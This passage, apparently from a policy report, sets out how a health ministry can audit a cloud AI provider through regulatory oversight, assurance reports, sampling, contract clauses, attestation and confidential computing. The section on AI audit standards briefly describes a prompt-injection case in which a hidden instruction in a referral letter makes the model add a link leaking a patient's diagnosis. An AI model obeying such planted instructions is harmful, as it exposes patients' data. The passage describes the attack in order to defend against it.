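A firm may use certificates and supplier reports only if it meets eight conditions, and even then it may not rely on them alone over time. It must be satisfied with the supplier's audit plan and the auditor's ability. It must check that the report is current and covers the systems and controls the firm cares about, and that later editions will cover them too. The auditor must have worked to recognised standards and tested whether the controls operated in practice. The firm must also have contractual rights to request a wider scope and, at its own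 discretion, to carry out individual or pooled audits. The ministry could use the same list when a bidder offers it a certificate.

### Direct oversight of 19 providers

A single bank has little power over a company the size of Amazon, so DORA also lets regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly. The EU's three supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), designated the first "critical" providers in November 2025, using the registers of contracts that financial firms must keep. ICTTF's *DORA* lists all 19. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, along with consultancies, telecoms companies and two operators of data-centre buildings, Equinix and InterXion.

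The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the European Banking Authority became lead overseer for all of these providers. A joint team of EU and national officials helps it oversee each one, and the providers pay for the oversight through fees.

| What the lead overseer may do | Limit |
|---|---|
| Demand contracts, incident reports and audit reports | The provider must obey a formal decision but may decline a "simple request" |
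| Examine records and summon the provider's representatives | Other people give interviews only if they consent |
| Enter and seal premises | It must give reasonable notice, unless there is an emergency or notice would make the inspection ineffective |
| Inspect premises outside the EU | The provider must consent, and the host country's authority must not object |
| Impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover | Six months at most, and only for failing to provide information, submit to inspection or report on remedies |
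| Recommend changes, including to subcontracting | The provider may refuse if it explains why within 60 days |

A provider therefore faces a penalty for locking out an inspector but not for rejecting the inspector's advice. If it rejects the advice without an adequate explanation, the overseer normally has to name it publicly. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That order would hurt the provider but also disrupt the banks, so supervisors have a strong reason to avoid it.

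The limit on foreign inspections is a serious weakness where the provider is American. Its engineers and the systems that build its software may be in Seattle, and the overseer could inspect them there only with the company's agreement. Without that agreement, the overseer has to work from the documents it can get. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported soon after the designations that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The ministry can do slightly better by writing the parent company's consent to foreign inspections into the contract, although the host government could still object.

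### What oversight has found

The regulators spent the end of 2025 setting up their examination teams and drafting plans for 2026. IBM, which is on the list, told readers to expect contract reviews, detailed assessments of high-risk areas and on-site inspections during the year. In July 2026, PwC Legal wrote that no designated provider had faced enforcement action, and that the real test would come when recommendations forced firms across the sector to rewrite their contracts.

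The absence of penalties is weak evidence of how well the providers are run. Regulators may have found no serious faults, or may have found some and persuaded the providers to correct them. Outsiders may never learn which, because DORA requires the overseer to publish penalties and inadequate responses, but not ordinary recommendations.

More information is public about failures than about inspections. According to the law firm Pillsbury, third parties caused almost a third of the major incidents that financial firms reported for 2025, though these third parties included other financial firms and infrastructure operators as well as technology suppliers. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* adds that only 10% of the incidents related to cybersecurity. System failures and external events were the main causes. Auditors looking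 only for intruders would therefore have missed the causes of most incidents, so the ministry's auditors should also test backups and the switch to the standby service.

The list of 19 does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Until Anthropic is listed, a bank that uses Claude in Microsoft Foundry has a regulator overseeing Microsoft but not Anthropic, which operates the inference. The ministry has no such regulator for either company, so it must write audit rights covering both.

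### What assurance reports test

Most customers never inspect a provider and read an assurance report instead. Three kinds are common, and they answer different questions.

| | What the auditor examines | What the customer receives | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, an American accountants' standard | Controls that the provider describes, against criteria for security and any optional topics it chooses. Type I covers their design on one date; Type II also covers their operation over several months | A detailed report with the tests and exceptions, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Services and subcontractors outside the described system |
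| ISO 27001, an international standard | Whether the organisation has a working system for managing security risks | A certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks | The individual test results, and any unit outside the certified scope |
| C5, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office | Detailed cloud security criteria, also in Type 1 and Type 2 versions | A detailed report, including information on data locations, jurisdiction and handling of government requests | Whether the customer's own stricter terms were kept |

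C5 comes closest to the ministry's needs. Since July 2024, German law has required it for cloud services that process health data. Its information on jurisdiction would help the ministry list the states that can compel disclosure. But a provider could hold all three and still breach the ministry's contract. If the provider's own rule lets 400 engineers around the world request temporary access rights, the auditor tests whether they followed the request procedure, but doesn't test compliance with the ministry's rule that only people in Schedule C may have access.

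A reader of a SOC 2 report should begin with the description of the system, because a report on a company's storage service may not cover the AI service it launched last year. The report may also exclude a subcontractor's controls, an exclusion known as a "carve-out". If another company owns the chips, a carve-out could exclude the controls on the machines that process the ministry's prompts. The reader should then check the list of exceptions, because the sales team will quote only the auditor's overall opinion, which may be favourable even if the auditor found that managers approved 2 of 25 access requests late.

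### Auditors who depend on the firm they audit

The provider normally chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Microsoft had this arrangement with Kratos, the firm that assessed its cloud for the Pentagon.

Some of the best evidence on this incentive comes from a field experiment on environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Under the ordinary system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more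 truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The effect may be smaller in cloud auditing, because large accounting firms have more reputation to lose than a local pollution auditor. The ministry can still copy the remedy cheaply by choosing and paying the auditor itself and asking a second one to repeat a few tests.

Audits also fail when nobody is suspected of dishonesty. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. It had passed its audits before an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates in 2011. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT found outdated software, a weak password and servers without antivirus protection. An auditor who mainly checks whether a company has an update policy can miss outdated servers.

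The most recent controversy concerns Delve, an American start-up that sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other certifications. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of selling fake compliance. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* traces the accusation to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports, in which the auditors' conclusions and test results were allegedly written in advance. Some customers paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of certifications. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and a class action followed.

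Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to the newsletter 1 Smart Business Story. Auditors do reuse text, so templates could explain a repeated typing error. They are a weaker explanation for the alleged prewritten results, because nobody can know the outcome of a test before doing it. But the leaked files were drafts, and a template might contain "no exceptions found" as filler for the auditor to replace. The case against Delve rests largely on one anonymous analysis, and no named insider has supported it.

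Whichever side is right, the ministry can protect itself by looking up the auditing firm's licence, calling the auditor named on the report, and asking to see the evidence behind five tests of its choosing. A genuine auditor should have working papers for each test.

### What AI audit standards add

General security standards predate chatbots and offer little guidance on prompts that trick a model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tries to fill this gap with its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026). The general requirements, such as an independent assessment at least once a year, come from the alliance's existing cloud standard. The new material covers a model's inputs and outputs.

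For inputs, auditors should confirm that the provider's filters are running and can detect or reject hostile prompts, including those that use several languages, images or hidden code. They should also check that the provider regularly hires or assigns people to attack its service and measures how many attacks the filters catch. For outputs, the provider should test for harmful text, answers that trigger unsafe actions in other software, and links that send the conversation to an outsider. In a hospital, for example, a hidden instruction in a referral letter could make the model add a web link containing the patient's diagnosis.

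These checks would improve the ministry's audit, but they mostly show that the provider has tested its service, and the auditor may not repeat the tests. Under many of the guidelines, the auditor also starts by examining policies and procedures, which was the weakness in DigiNotar's case. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has a similar limit because certification covers how an organisation manages its AI systems rather than how any one model performs.

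The ministry's auditors should also run their own check that the model in Schedule D was the one that answered the ministry's doctors. They should compare the model version in a sample of request records with the provider's installation records for the same machines and dates.

### How many sessions to check

An auditor can rarely read every record of an engineer's work, so the size of the sample determines what the audit can detect. Suppose 1% of administrator sessions break the ministry's rules. An auditor who checks 100 randomly chosen sessions has a 37% chance of finding no breaches (0.99 to the power of 100), so a provider that regularly breaks the rules could easily pass. With 300 sessions, the chance of missing every breach falls to 5%.

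If a share p of sessions breaks the rule, the probability that a random sample of n sessions contains no breaches is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Sessions checked | Chance of missing every breach if 1% break the rule | If 0.1% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | 5% |

Auditors preparing assurance reports often test about 25 instances of a control that operates frequently. A sample that size may reveal that a procedure has broken down, but it will usually miss occasional misuse. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, an auditor needs to test a number of sessions roughly equal to three divided by the share of sessions that break the rule.

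The formula assumes a very large log. If the ministry's service had only 1,200 sessions a year and 12 broke the rules, a sample of 300 would miss all 12 about 3% of the time. The formula also assumes the auditor recognises a breach when reading it, which Microsoft's digital escorts often could not do. If the auditor recognises only half the breaches, the chance of finding none in 300 sessions rises from 5% to 22%.

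Software can check some rules in every session, such as whether the engineer's name is in Schedule C and whether the rights expired after two hours. People can then focus on questions of judgement, such as whether the commands matched the stated reason. Reviewing 300 sessions at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. The auditor should also read every emergency session, since those are few and carry more risk, but must keep them separate from the random sample when estimating how common breaches are.

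All these figures hold only if the log is complete and the auditor, not the provider, draws the sample. Other records can reveal some sessions missing from the log. If the support desk closed 140 tickets that needed an engineer's access but the log contains only 131 matching sessions, the provider has to explain the other nine tickets. Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation can make the records harder to falsify, but they also have gaps.

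### Inspections and other customers

Providers object that inspections endanger their other customers. An auditor in a shared hall walks past machines belonging to banks and rival hospitals, and one who reads a shared log may see those customers' names or data. Auditors who take copies of detailed security plans could also lose them, and the plans would be valuable to a thief. The number of visits is also a problem. If 5,000 customers each sent a team for three days a year, the provider would have about 60 teams on its premises every working day.

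The objection is strong for buildings and shared management software, but weak for records of the ministry's own service. A record of which engineers logged in to the ministry's machines exposes nobody else's data except the engineers' names. If a log covers several customers, the provider can remove the other customers' entries while the auditor watches to make sure the ministry's entries are kept. Auditors can read security plans in a locked room without taking copies.

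Pooled audits reduce the number of visits to a provider. Several customers of the same provider agree on a list of questions, appoint one team and share the results. Financial firms in the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group have examined Google's and Amazon's clouds in this way. If a thorough audit costs €400,000 and 20 customers split the bill equally, each pays €20,000. A large group also has more bargaining power than one ministry and can afford people who understand the provider's systems.

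The disadvantage is that a pooled team examines what its members have in common. Twenty banks would probably want to know about backups and payment systems, but might not care whether a doctor's prompt entered a safety log. The ministry could join other health services in a pooled audit of the buildings and shared software, and use its own auditors to check its sessions, prompts and model versions.

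### The ministry's audit clause

This clause uses the definitions and schedules of the ministry's other clauses.

1. **Inspectors.** The ministry, the health-data regulator and any auditor that either appoints may inspect. The provider may reject an auditor only for a conflict of interest or a failed security check, and must give its reasons within five working days.
2. **Records.** Inspectors may examine all records of access, requests, software changes and outgoing network traffic that concern ministry data. They may also examine support tickets, staff rosters, subcontracts and earlier audit findings.
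3. **Systems and sites.** Inspectors may examine every system that can reach ministry data, and enter every site in Schedule A and every place where a person in Schedule C works. The parent company consents to inspection of its own premises on the same terms.
4. **Notice.** The ministry shall give ten working days' notice of a planned inspection. Twice a year, it may inspect without notice. When an inspection is announced or begins, the provider shall preserve all relevant records, including earlier versions.
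5. **Frequency.** The ministry may carry out one planned inspection a year, and another after any breach or reasonable suspicion of one. These limits do not apply to the regulator.
6. **Samples and copies.** The provider shall supply a numbered list of all sessions and requests, from which the inspectors choose. They may take copies after the provider, in their presence, has removed other customers' data.
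7. **Subcontractors.** The model's maker and subcontractors at every tier shall grant the same rights in writing before they handle ministry data.
8. **Assurance reports.** The provider shall supply each full report within 30 days of receiving it, with all exceptions and exclusions. No report replaces an inspection.
9. **Other customers.** If an inspection would endanger another customer, the provider may propose a different way to check the same point. The ministry shall accept it if it gives equally good evidence. The rest of the inspection continues meanwhile.
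10. **Cost.** Each side pays its own costs. If the inspectors find a serious breach, the provider pays for that inspection and the next one.
11. **Repair.** The provider shall stop any unauthorised access at once, correct other serious faults within five working days and correct the rest within 30. The inspectors shall then repeat the failed tests.

The ministry would have to budget for this. If reading 300 sessions takes 100 hours at €150 an hour, and two auditors spend ten days on the rest of the audit at €1,500 a day each, the annual cost is €45,000, or less than 0.5% of the yearly contract price. Unannounced visits and a second auditor's checks would cost extra.

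A large provider may refuse some of these terms to a customer worth €10 million a year. The ministry could give up the unannounced visits to shared buildings first, since walking through a data hall reveals little about who has read a record. It should insist on the full session list and the right to choose its own sample, because otherwise the provider would decide what the auditors see.

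## Checking compliance by technical means

An auditor who samples administrator sessions, however well, still relies on records that the provider made. Some technical checks rely instead on the speed of light or on a secret that the provider does not hold. These checks suit some of the ministry's conditions much better than others.

### Measuring distance by reply time

A signal in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so the time a device takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A check works like this:

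1. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the device a random number.
2. The device signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took.

If the exchange took t milliseconds, the device is at most 200 × t/2 km from the server. A round trip of 4 ms therefore puts it within 400 km. The provider cannot prepare the answer in advance on a nearby computer, because nobody knows the number until the server sends it.

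Delays can only make a device look farther away than it is. Cables take detours, busy equipment delays messages, and each millisecond the device spends on the signature adds 100 km to the limit. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the device is far away, so the server should repeat the exchange many times and keep the fastest result. Someone could still cheat to some extent by using radio links or newer hollow fibres, which carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond. Allowing for those, the limit for a 4 ms reply is 600 km.

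If the landmark is in the ministry's capital and the nearest border is 150 km away, the device must answer within 1.5 ms to show that it is in the country, or within 1 ms if the ministry wants to allow for the faster links. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the device must be within range of all of them. If two servers 300 km apart each get a reply in 2 ms, the device is in a lens-shaped area about 100 km wide and 265 km long.

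CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but not a data centre in Singapore from one across the water in Johor. The checks also cannot confirm the street addresses in the ministry's contract, so someone still has to visit them.

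A fast reply proves that one device is near, but not that the data is nowhere else. A chip in the capital can answer within a millisecond while the machine beside it sends the ministry's prompts to another continent. A 20-kilobyte referral letter takes only 16 microseconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. No exchange of messages can rule out a second copy, because whoever holds it can stay silent.

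The device that answers the location check might not be the one that runs the model. The ministry can close this smaller gap by requiring that the same key answer the check and set up the encrypted connection for prompts. It would then know that each prompt goes first to a machine inside the circle.

### Locating exported chips

Reply-time checks suit export controls better, because chips cannot be copied. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom may divert them. By one estimate, more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

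Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways of finding out where a chip is: visits by inspectors, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which can use reply times or satellite positioning. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and reply-time checks met all four criteria. Satellite positioning is far more precise than reply-time checks but did not meet all four. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) explains that reply times are harder to falsify.

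The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than reply-time checks in any of them. This was a simulation rather than a trial, and Feldgoise says that the checks have serious limitations and that inspectors should follow up the leads. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet. The regulator would see that the chip had stopped answering, but could not tell from this alone whether it had been smuggled, had broken down or was in storage.

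*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough for the checks, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

Nvidia already has software that does part of this checking. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for managing data centres, which it then described as "opt-in". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date. It will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The tool judges location from operating data that the servers report and from communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU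 Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The software monitors more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number in the smuggling estimate. Operators who volunteered for it were probably not the ones hiding chips, so the new requirement matters more than that total. But a smuggler who buys through a front company has no reason to install the software, and Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be reporting. The ministry could ask a neocloud bidder to share its Fleet Intelligence results, which would be useful evidence about the chips but not about the records.

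### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks for advanced exported chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) listed several acceptable methods. A company could arrange periodic audits at the buyer's site or use reply-time checks through a trusted landmark server. An American-headquartered company could instead certify that all the chips were accounted for, if the Commerce Secretary found that it kept secure control of them. Certification is much cheaper for a company such as Microsoft, but the government would again be relying on the company's statement about itself.

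The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named it among three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The bill had not become law by then.

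The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that when he raised the technical questions with Nvidia's staff in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips. The claim of infeasibility is hard to sustain now that Nvidia imposes its own location tool on customers, though nobody has yet shown how well the checks work against smugglers who try to defeat them.

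Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the better objection that a chip's location is weak evidence of who uses it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore help to enforce the limits on where chips go, but enforcing the November 2026 rule on remote access still requires checking who owns and controls the customer.

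### Remote attestation

For conditions on access and software, the ministry needs to know what is running on a machine it cannot see. Remote attestation gives it a signed answer. On an AI chip with this feature, the process has five steps:

1. **Manufacture.** The chip maker fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Start-up.** The chip refuses to load firmware, its built-in software, unless the maker has signed it. It also computes a digital fingerprint of what it loads.
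3. **Challenge.** The ministry's own computer sends a random number, so that the provider cannot replay an old answer.
4. **Report.** The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprints and settings.
5. **Decision.** The ministry's computer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the fingerprints against an approved list. It sends patient data only if everything matches.

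The server's main processor produces a similar report on the operating system and the program that serves the model. The ministry has to check both reports, because an uncompromised chip would not protect the prompts if the processor were compromised.

This lets the ministry enforce two of its clauses instead of only auditing them. If the provider installs an update without approval, the fingerprint changes and the ministry's computer stops sending requests. If the approved program also takes a fingerprint of the weights when it loads them, the ministry can confirm that its doctors are using the model in its contract. But a harmless update that someone forgot to announce would also stop the service, and hospitals would have to switch to the standby.

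The reliability of these checks depends on who controls the root key, the manufacturer's top-level key used to certify all the others. Nvidia controls it for its own AI chips, and Intel or AMD for the main processor. Amazon signs the reports for its Nitro system itself, so customers check the provider's statement against the provider's own key. This still protects them against a dishonest Amazon employee, but gives little protection against a decision by Amazon itself.

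All four companies are American, which matters to a ministry that wants to keep foreign states out. A US authority might try to order Nvidia to sign altered firmware, but the ministry would notice the new fingerprint and could refuse the firmware. It would get no such warning if somebody used the root key to certify a fake chip. That would be far more drastic than serving a warrant for stored files, but the ministry has no technical check that can rule it out.

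A matching fingerprint also proves only that the software is the approved version. If that version writes every prompt to a log, the report will still match. Someone the ministry trusts has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint. Developers of proprietary models may refuse to show their code to a customer, but might let an independent laboratory review it.

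### Confidential computing on AI chips

Attestation identifies the software, and confidential computing prevents the administrator from accessing it while it runs. The two should be used together, because encrypting a prompt for an unidentified machine would be pointless.

Once the ministry's computer has accepted the reports, it encrypts a doctor's prompt with a key that only the protected environment can use. The provider's network equipment carries the prompt but cannot read it. The main processor decrypts it inside a protected virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can access only in encrypted form. The processor then sends the text over an encrypted link to the AI chip, which blocks outside access to its memory while the model computes an answer. The answer returns the same way. An engineer investigating a fault can restart the machine but cannot read the prompt. Customer-held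 keys do not give this protection because they cover only stored files.

The model's developer benefits as well, because its weights can stay unreadable to the host, as level 4 of RAND's security scale requires.

The protection covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If a safety filter, search index or abuse log sits outside it, either that component receives no text or the text leaves the environment. A developer that requires human review of prompts, as the developer of Claude Fable 5.2 does on Amazon's service, cannot offer the ministry full protection unless it waives that requirement. Faults are also harder to fix, because the crash reports engineers rely on may contain data they are not allowed to see.

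Confidential computing has also been limited in scale. Ansari, citing earlier research, notes that the H100 did not support it for work spread over several chips, and that Nvidia had said it would add this in its next generation. A large model needs several chips, so the ministry should ask bidders to demonstrate the feature on the servers they intend to use, running the chosen model at the busiest expected load.

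### What physical access changes

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have published attacks that defeat some of these protections on server processors. The makers generally regard such attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent. That may be reasonable for a bank that runs servers in its own guarded building, but in a cloud contract the provider, whose access the ministry wants to limit, already has physical access to the machine.

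A successful attack could expose the data on one server. It could also expose a key that signs attestation reports, which might let an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The ministry would see valid signatures in both cases.

Design faults can weaken protection even if no one touches the machine. Ansari recounts that researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, an older protection from Intel, and that the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, warns of leaks through power use and timing. Manufacturers can repair some of these faults with new firmware. To fix others, the owner has to replace the hardware, as they would if an encryption method built into the chip became obsolete.

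Confidential computing is still useful despite these weaknesses. Without it, an administrator abroad can read prompts over an ordinary connection and leave little trace, but when it is in place a thief usually needs skill, equipment and time with physical access to the right server. A foreign court order would also be harder to carry out, because the provider would have to attack its own machines rather than simply open a file.

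The ministry can make that physical attack riskier. Its service fits in four servers, so the provider could keep them in one locked cabinet with numbered seals and a camera. The ministry would record the identity of each chip and reject reports from any other chip. If a different company guards the building, an attacker would also need help from that company's staff. Ansari recommends a similar standard for treaties on AI hardware, comparing it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can make tampering likely to show even though they cannot make it impossible.

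### Tamper-evident logs

Tamper-evident logs, such as the one Microsoft promised for Data Guardian, usually chain their fingerprints by this formula:

fₙ = H(fₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a public function that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that give the same string.

The protection depends on how often the provider sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party. If the ministry receives one every minute, anyone who wants to remove an entry unnoticed must do it before the next one is sent. The ministry and the health-data regulator should also compare the fingerprints they receive. Otherwise the provider could keep two logs and show each of them a different one.

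The ministry's access clause already requires a copy of each session record while the session is running, which is better than a fingerprint. Fingerprints are more useful for logs that cover many customers. The provider cannot send the ministry a list of what engineers did for rival hospitals, but it can send a fingerprint of that list without revealing the contents. When auditors inspect the list months later, they can check it against the fingerprint to see whether the provider has edited it.

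A more elaborate version arranges the fingerprints in a tree, where each one covers the two below it. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the provider then needs only about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. Web browsers already rely on this method. After the break-in at DigiNotar, Google and others developed public logs of the certificates that identify websites, so that a site's owner can discover a false certificate. Several organisations run these logs and many others watch them, whereas a provider's access log has far fewer outside observers.

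The method cannot show that every instance of access was logged. One remedy is a gateway that grants an engineer access only after it has recorded the request and received a receipt from the ministry's computer. Attestation can then show that the ministry's servers accept commands only from that gateway. This does not rule out physical access or faults in the gateway's software, so the ministry still has to trust the provider, but on fewer points.

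### What usage patterns reveal

Some conditions require the cloud provider to check whether a customer has crossed a computing threshold or is training a large model without having declared it. The provider can learn a good deal without looking inside the customer's workload, because its systems already measure chip-hours, electricity, network traffic and how hard each chip is working.

Training and inference look different in measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange results at high speed, whereas inference rises and falls with users' requests. Ansari reports that classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, used such measurements to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, without reading anyone's data.

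A classifier's accuracy is less reassuring when undeclared training runs are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It flags 95 of the 100 runs but also 495 of the 9,900 other jobs, so only 16% of its 590 flags are correct. The provider can raise that share by checking only customers who use very large amounts of computing, since few of the other jobs are that big.

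The customers in the test were also not trying to hide what they were running. Ansari notes that no one has systematically tested these classifiers against jobs disguised as other work, and that accuracy falls when a customer splits a training run among several providers. The test measured only whether the classifiers could recognize AI training, so it does not show that a provider could catch a retailer who trains a language model on chips declared for product recommendations.

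Electricity use gives a cruder signal. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A government doesn't need the operator's help to find a site that uses far more than this, but the site may not be training a model, since a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

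Chips might one day report what work they have done. The H100 already counts its operations and memory traffic, but its maker designed those counters to find faults, and someone who controls the firmware may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began now, they would be common between 2032 and 2034.

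These measurements do not show the content of the work. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the limit on confirming training data also applied to confirming safety tests. A government that wants to know whether a developer ran a safety test has to require access to the developer's code and data or find other proof.

### The surveillance objection

In *Compute Monitoring* (2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lisa Lu argues that compelled access may violate the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

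The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so Lu first has to show that a company's search can count as the government's. Courts have treated a company as a government agent when it searches mainly to help the authorities. In cases about child abuse images, they accepted that Facebook and Microsoft had their own business reasons for searching. One appeals court stressed that the law required Google to report images it knew of, but not to search for them. Cloud providers have not publicly indicated that they examine the models their customers train. If a law required them to start, they could hardly claim to be doing so on their own initiative.

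For the Fourth Amendment to apply, the customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypted data to a locked briefcase, which courts have protected. Orin Kerr, a law professor, disagrees and likens encryption to translating a text, which the amendment has not historically protected. Courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud. Records of how much computing a customer used have less protection because the customer shares them with the provider in the ordinary course of business.

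Lu also argues from the First Amendment that computer code is a form of expression, so a law that forces a provider to write decryption tools compels it to speak. This seems the weaker of the two arguments, because a court might see a decryption tool as a technical duty similar to one that American telephone companies have had since 1994, when they were first required to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps.

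Lu's distinction between objective measurements and content is practical for anyone writing a condition. A provider can report processing power and the length of a training run from its own records, but a bill for chip-hours doesn't show what a model can do. The US government's 2024 draft rule also covered models that could help with malicious hacking, without explaining how a provider should judge this.

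The US Constitution would probably not help the ministry, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a foreigner's property in another country. The ministry has to rely on its own data protection law and on keeping readable text away from the provider.

Supporters of monitoring, such as Heim and colleagues, reply that most of it needs only information that providers already hold. Egan and Heim propose that providers add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. For more detailed questions, confidential computing could let a customer prove one fact, such as that it had run a required safety test on a model, and keep the rest private, including the model itself. Ansari describes this use as still in the research stage, although companies already sell the underlying hardware features to protect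 customers' data.

Hiding data from the provider conflicts with monitoring for misuse, and better engineering can only reduce that conflict. Hardware that hides patients' records from the provider would also hide a criminal's prompts. The provider could run a misuse filter inside the protected environment and receive only its alarms, and the ministry could check the filter's fingerprint. But a filter for self-harm would flag many psychiatric notes, and each alarm would reveal something about a patient to the provider. The ministry should require the filter to send its alarms to the ministry's own staff, who are already allowed to read the records.

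### The checks compared

The last column describes late 2026 and draws partly on Ansari's ratings.

| Condition | Best available check | What remains on trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records stay in the country | Reply-time check on the machine that receives the prompts | That no copy goes elsewhere | Method works; few providers offer it to customers |
| Chips stay where the licence allows | Reply-time check, with a visit if a chip stops answering | Who uses the chips | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 chips; resistance to smugglers unproven |
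| Administrators cannot read prompts | Confidential computing, with reports that the customer checks | The chip makers' root keys; that nobody attacks the hardware | On sale; weak against a skilled attacker beside the server |
| Only approved software and models run | Attestation against a list of approved fingerprints | That the approved version has no hidden fault | Hardware on sale; needs custom engineering and code review |
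| The provider records every administrator session | Tamper-evident log, with fingerprints sent to the customer | That no route avoids the log | Ready |
| A customer stays below a computing limit | Chip-hours from billing records | What the customer rents elsewhere | Ready |
| A customer uses chips for the declared purpose | Classifier that works from usage patterns | That the customer is not disguising the work | Usable with honest customers; evasion untested |
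| The provider reports foreign court orders | None | The whole condition | Not available |

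## Responding when a condition is broken

Sooner or later, an audit or technical check will probably show that the provider has broken a term. The contract should set out the consequences in advance, partly because they affect whether the provider breaks the term.

### What a breach has to cost

Suppose the provider could save €6 million over the four years by breaking the contract in two ways, sending overflow requests to spare machines abroad and using its ordinary night shift in another country for repairs. If the provider thinks the ministry has a 20% chance of finding out, a €20 million loss on discovery would cost it only €4 million on average, so breaking the contract would still pay. Complying would be cheaper only if the loss exceeded €30 million.

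For a gain G and a chance of discovery p, the loss L has to satisfy:

L > G / p

L covers everything the provider would lose, including damages, repaid savings and customers who leave after reading about the case.

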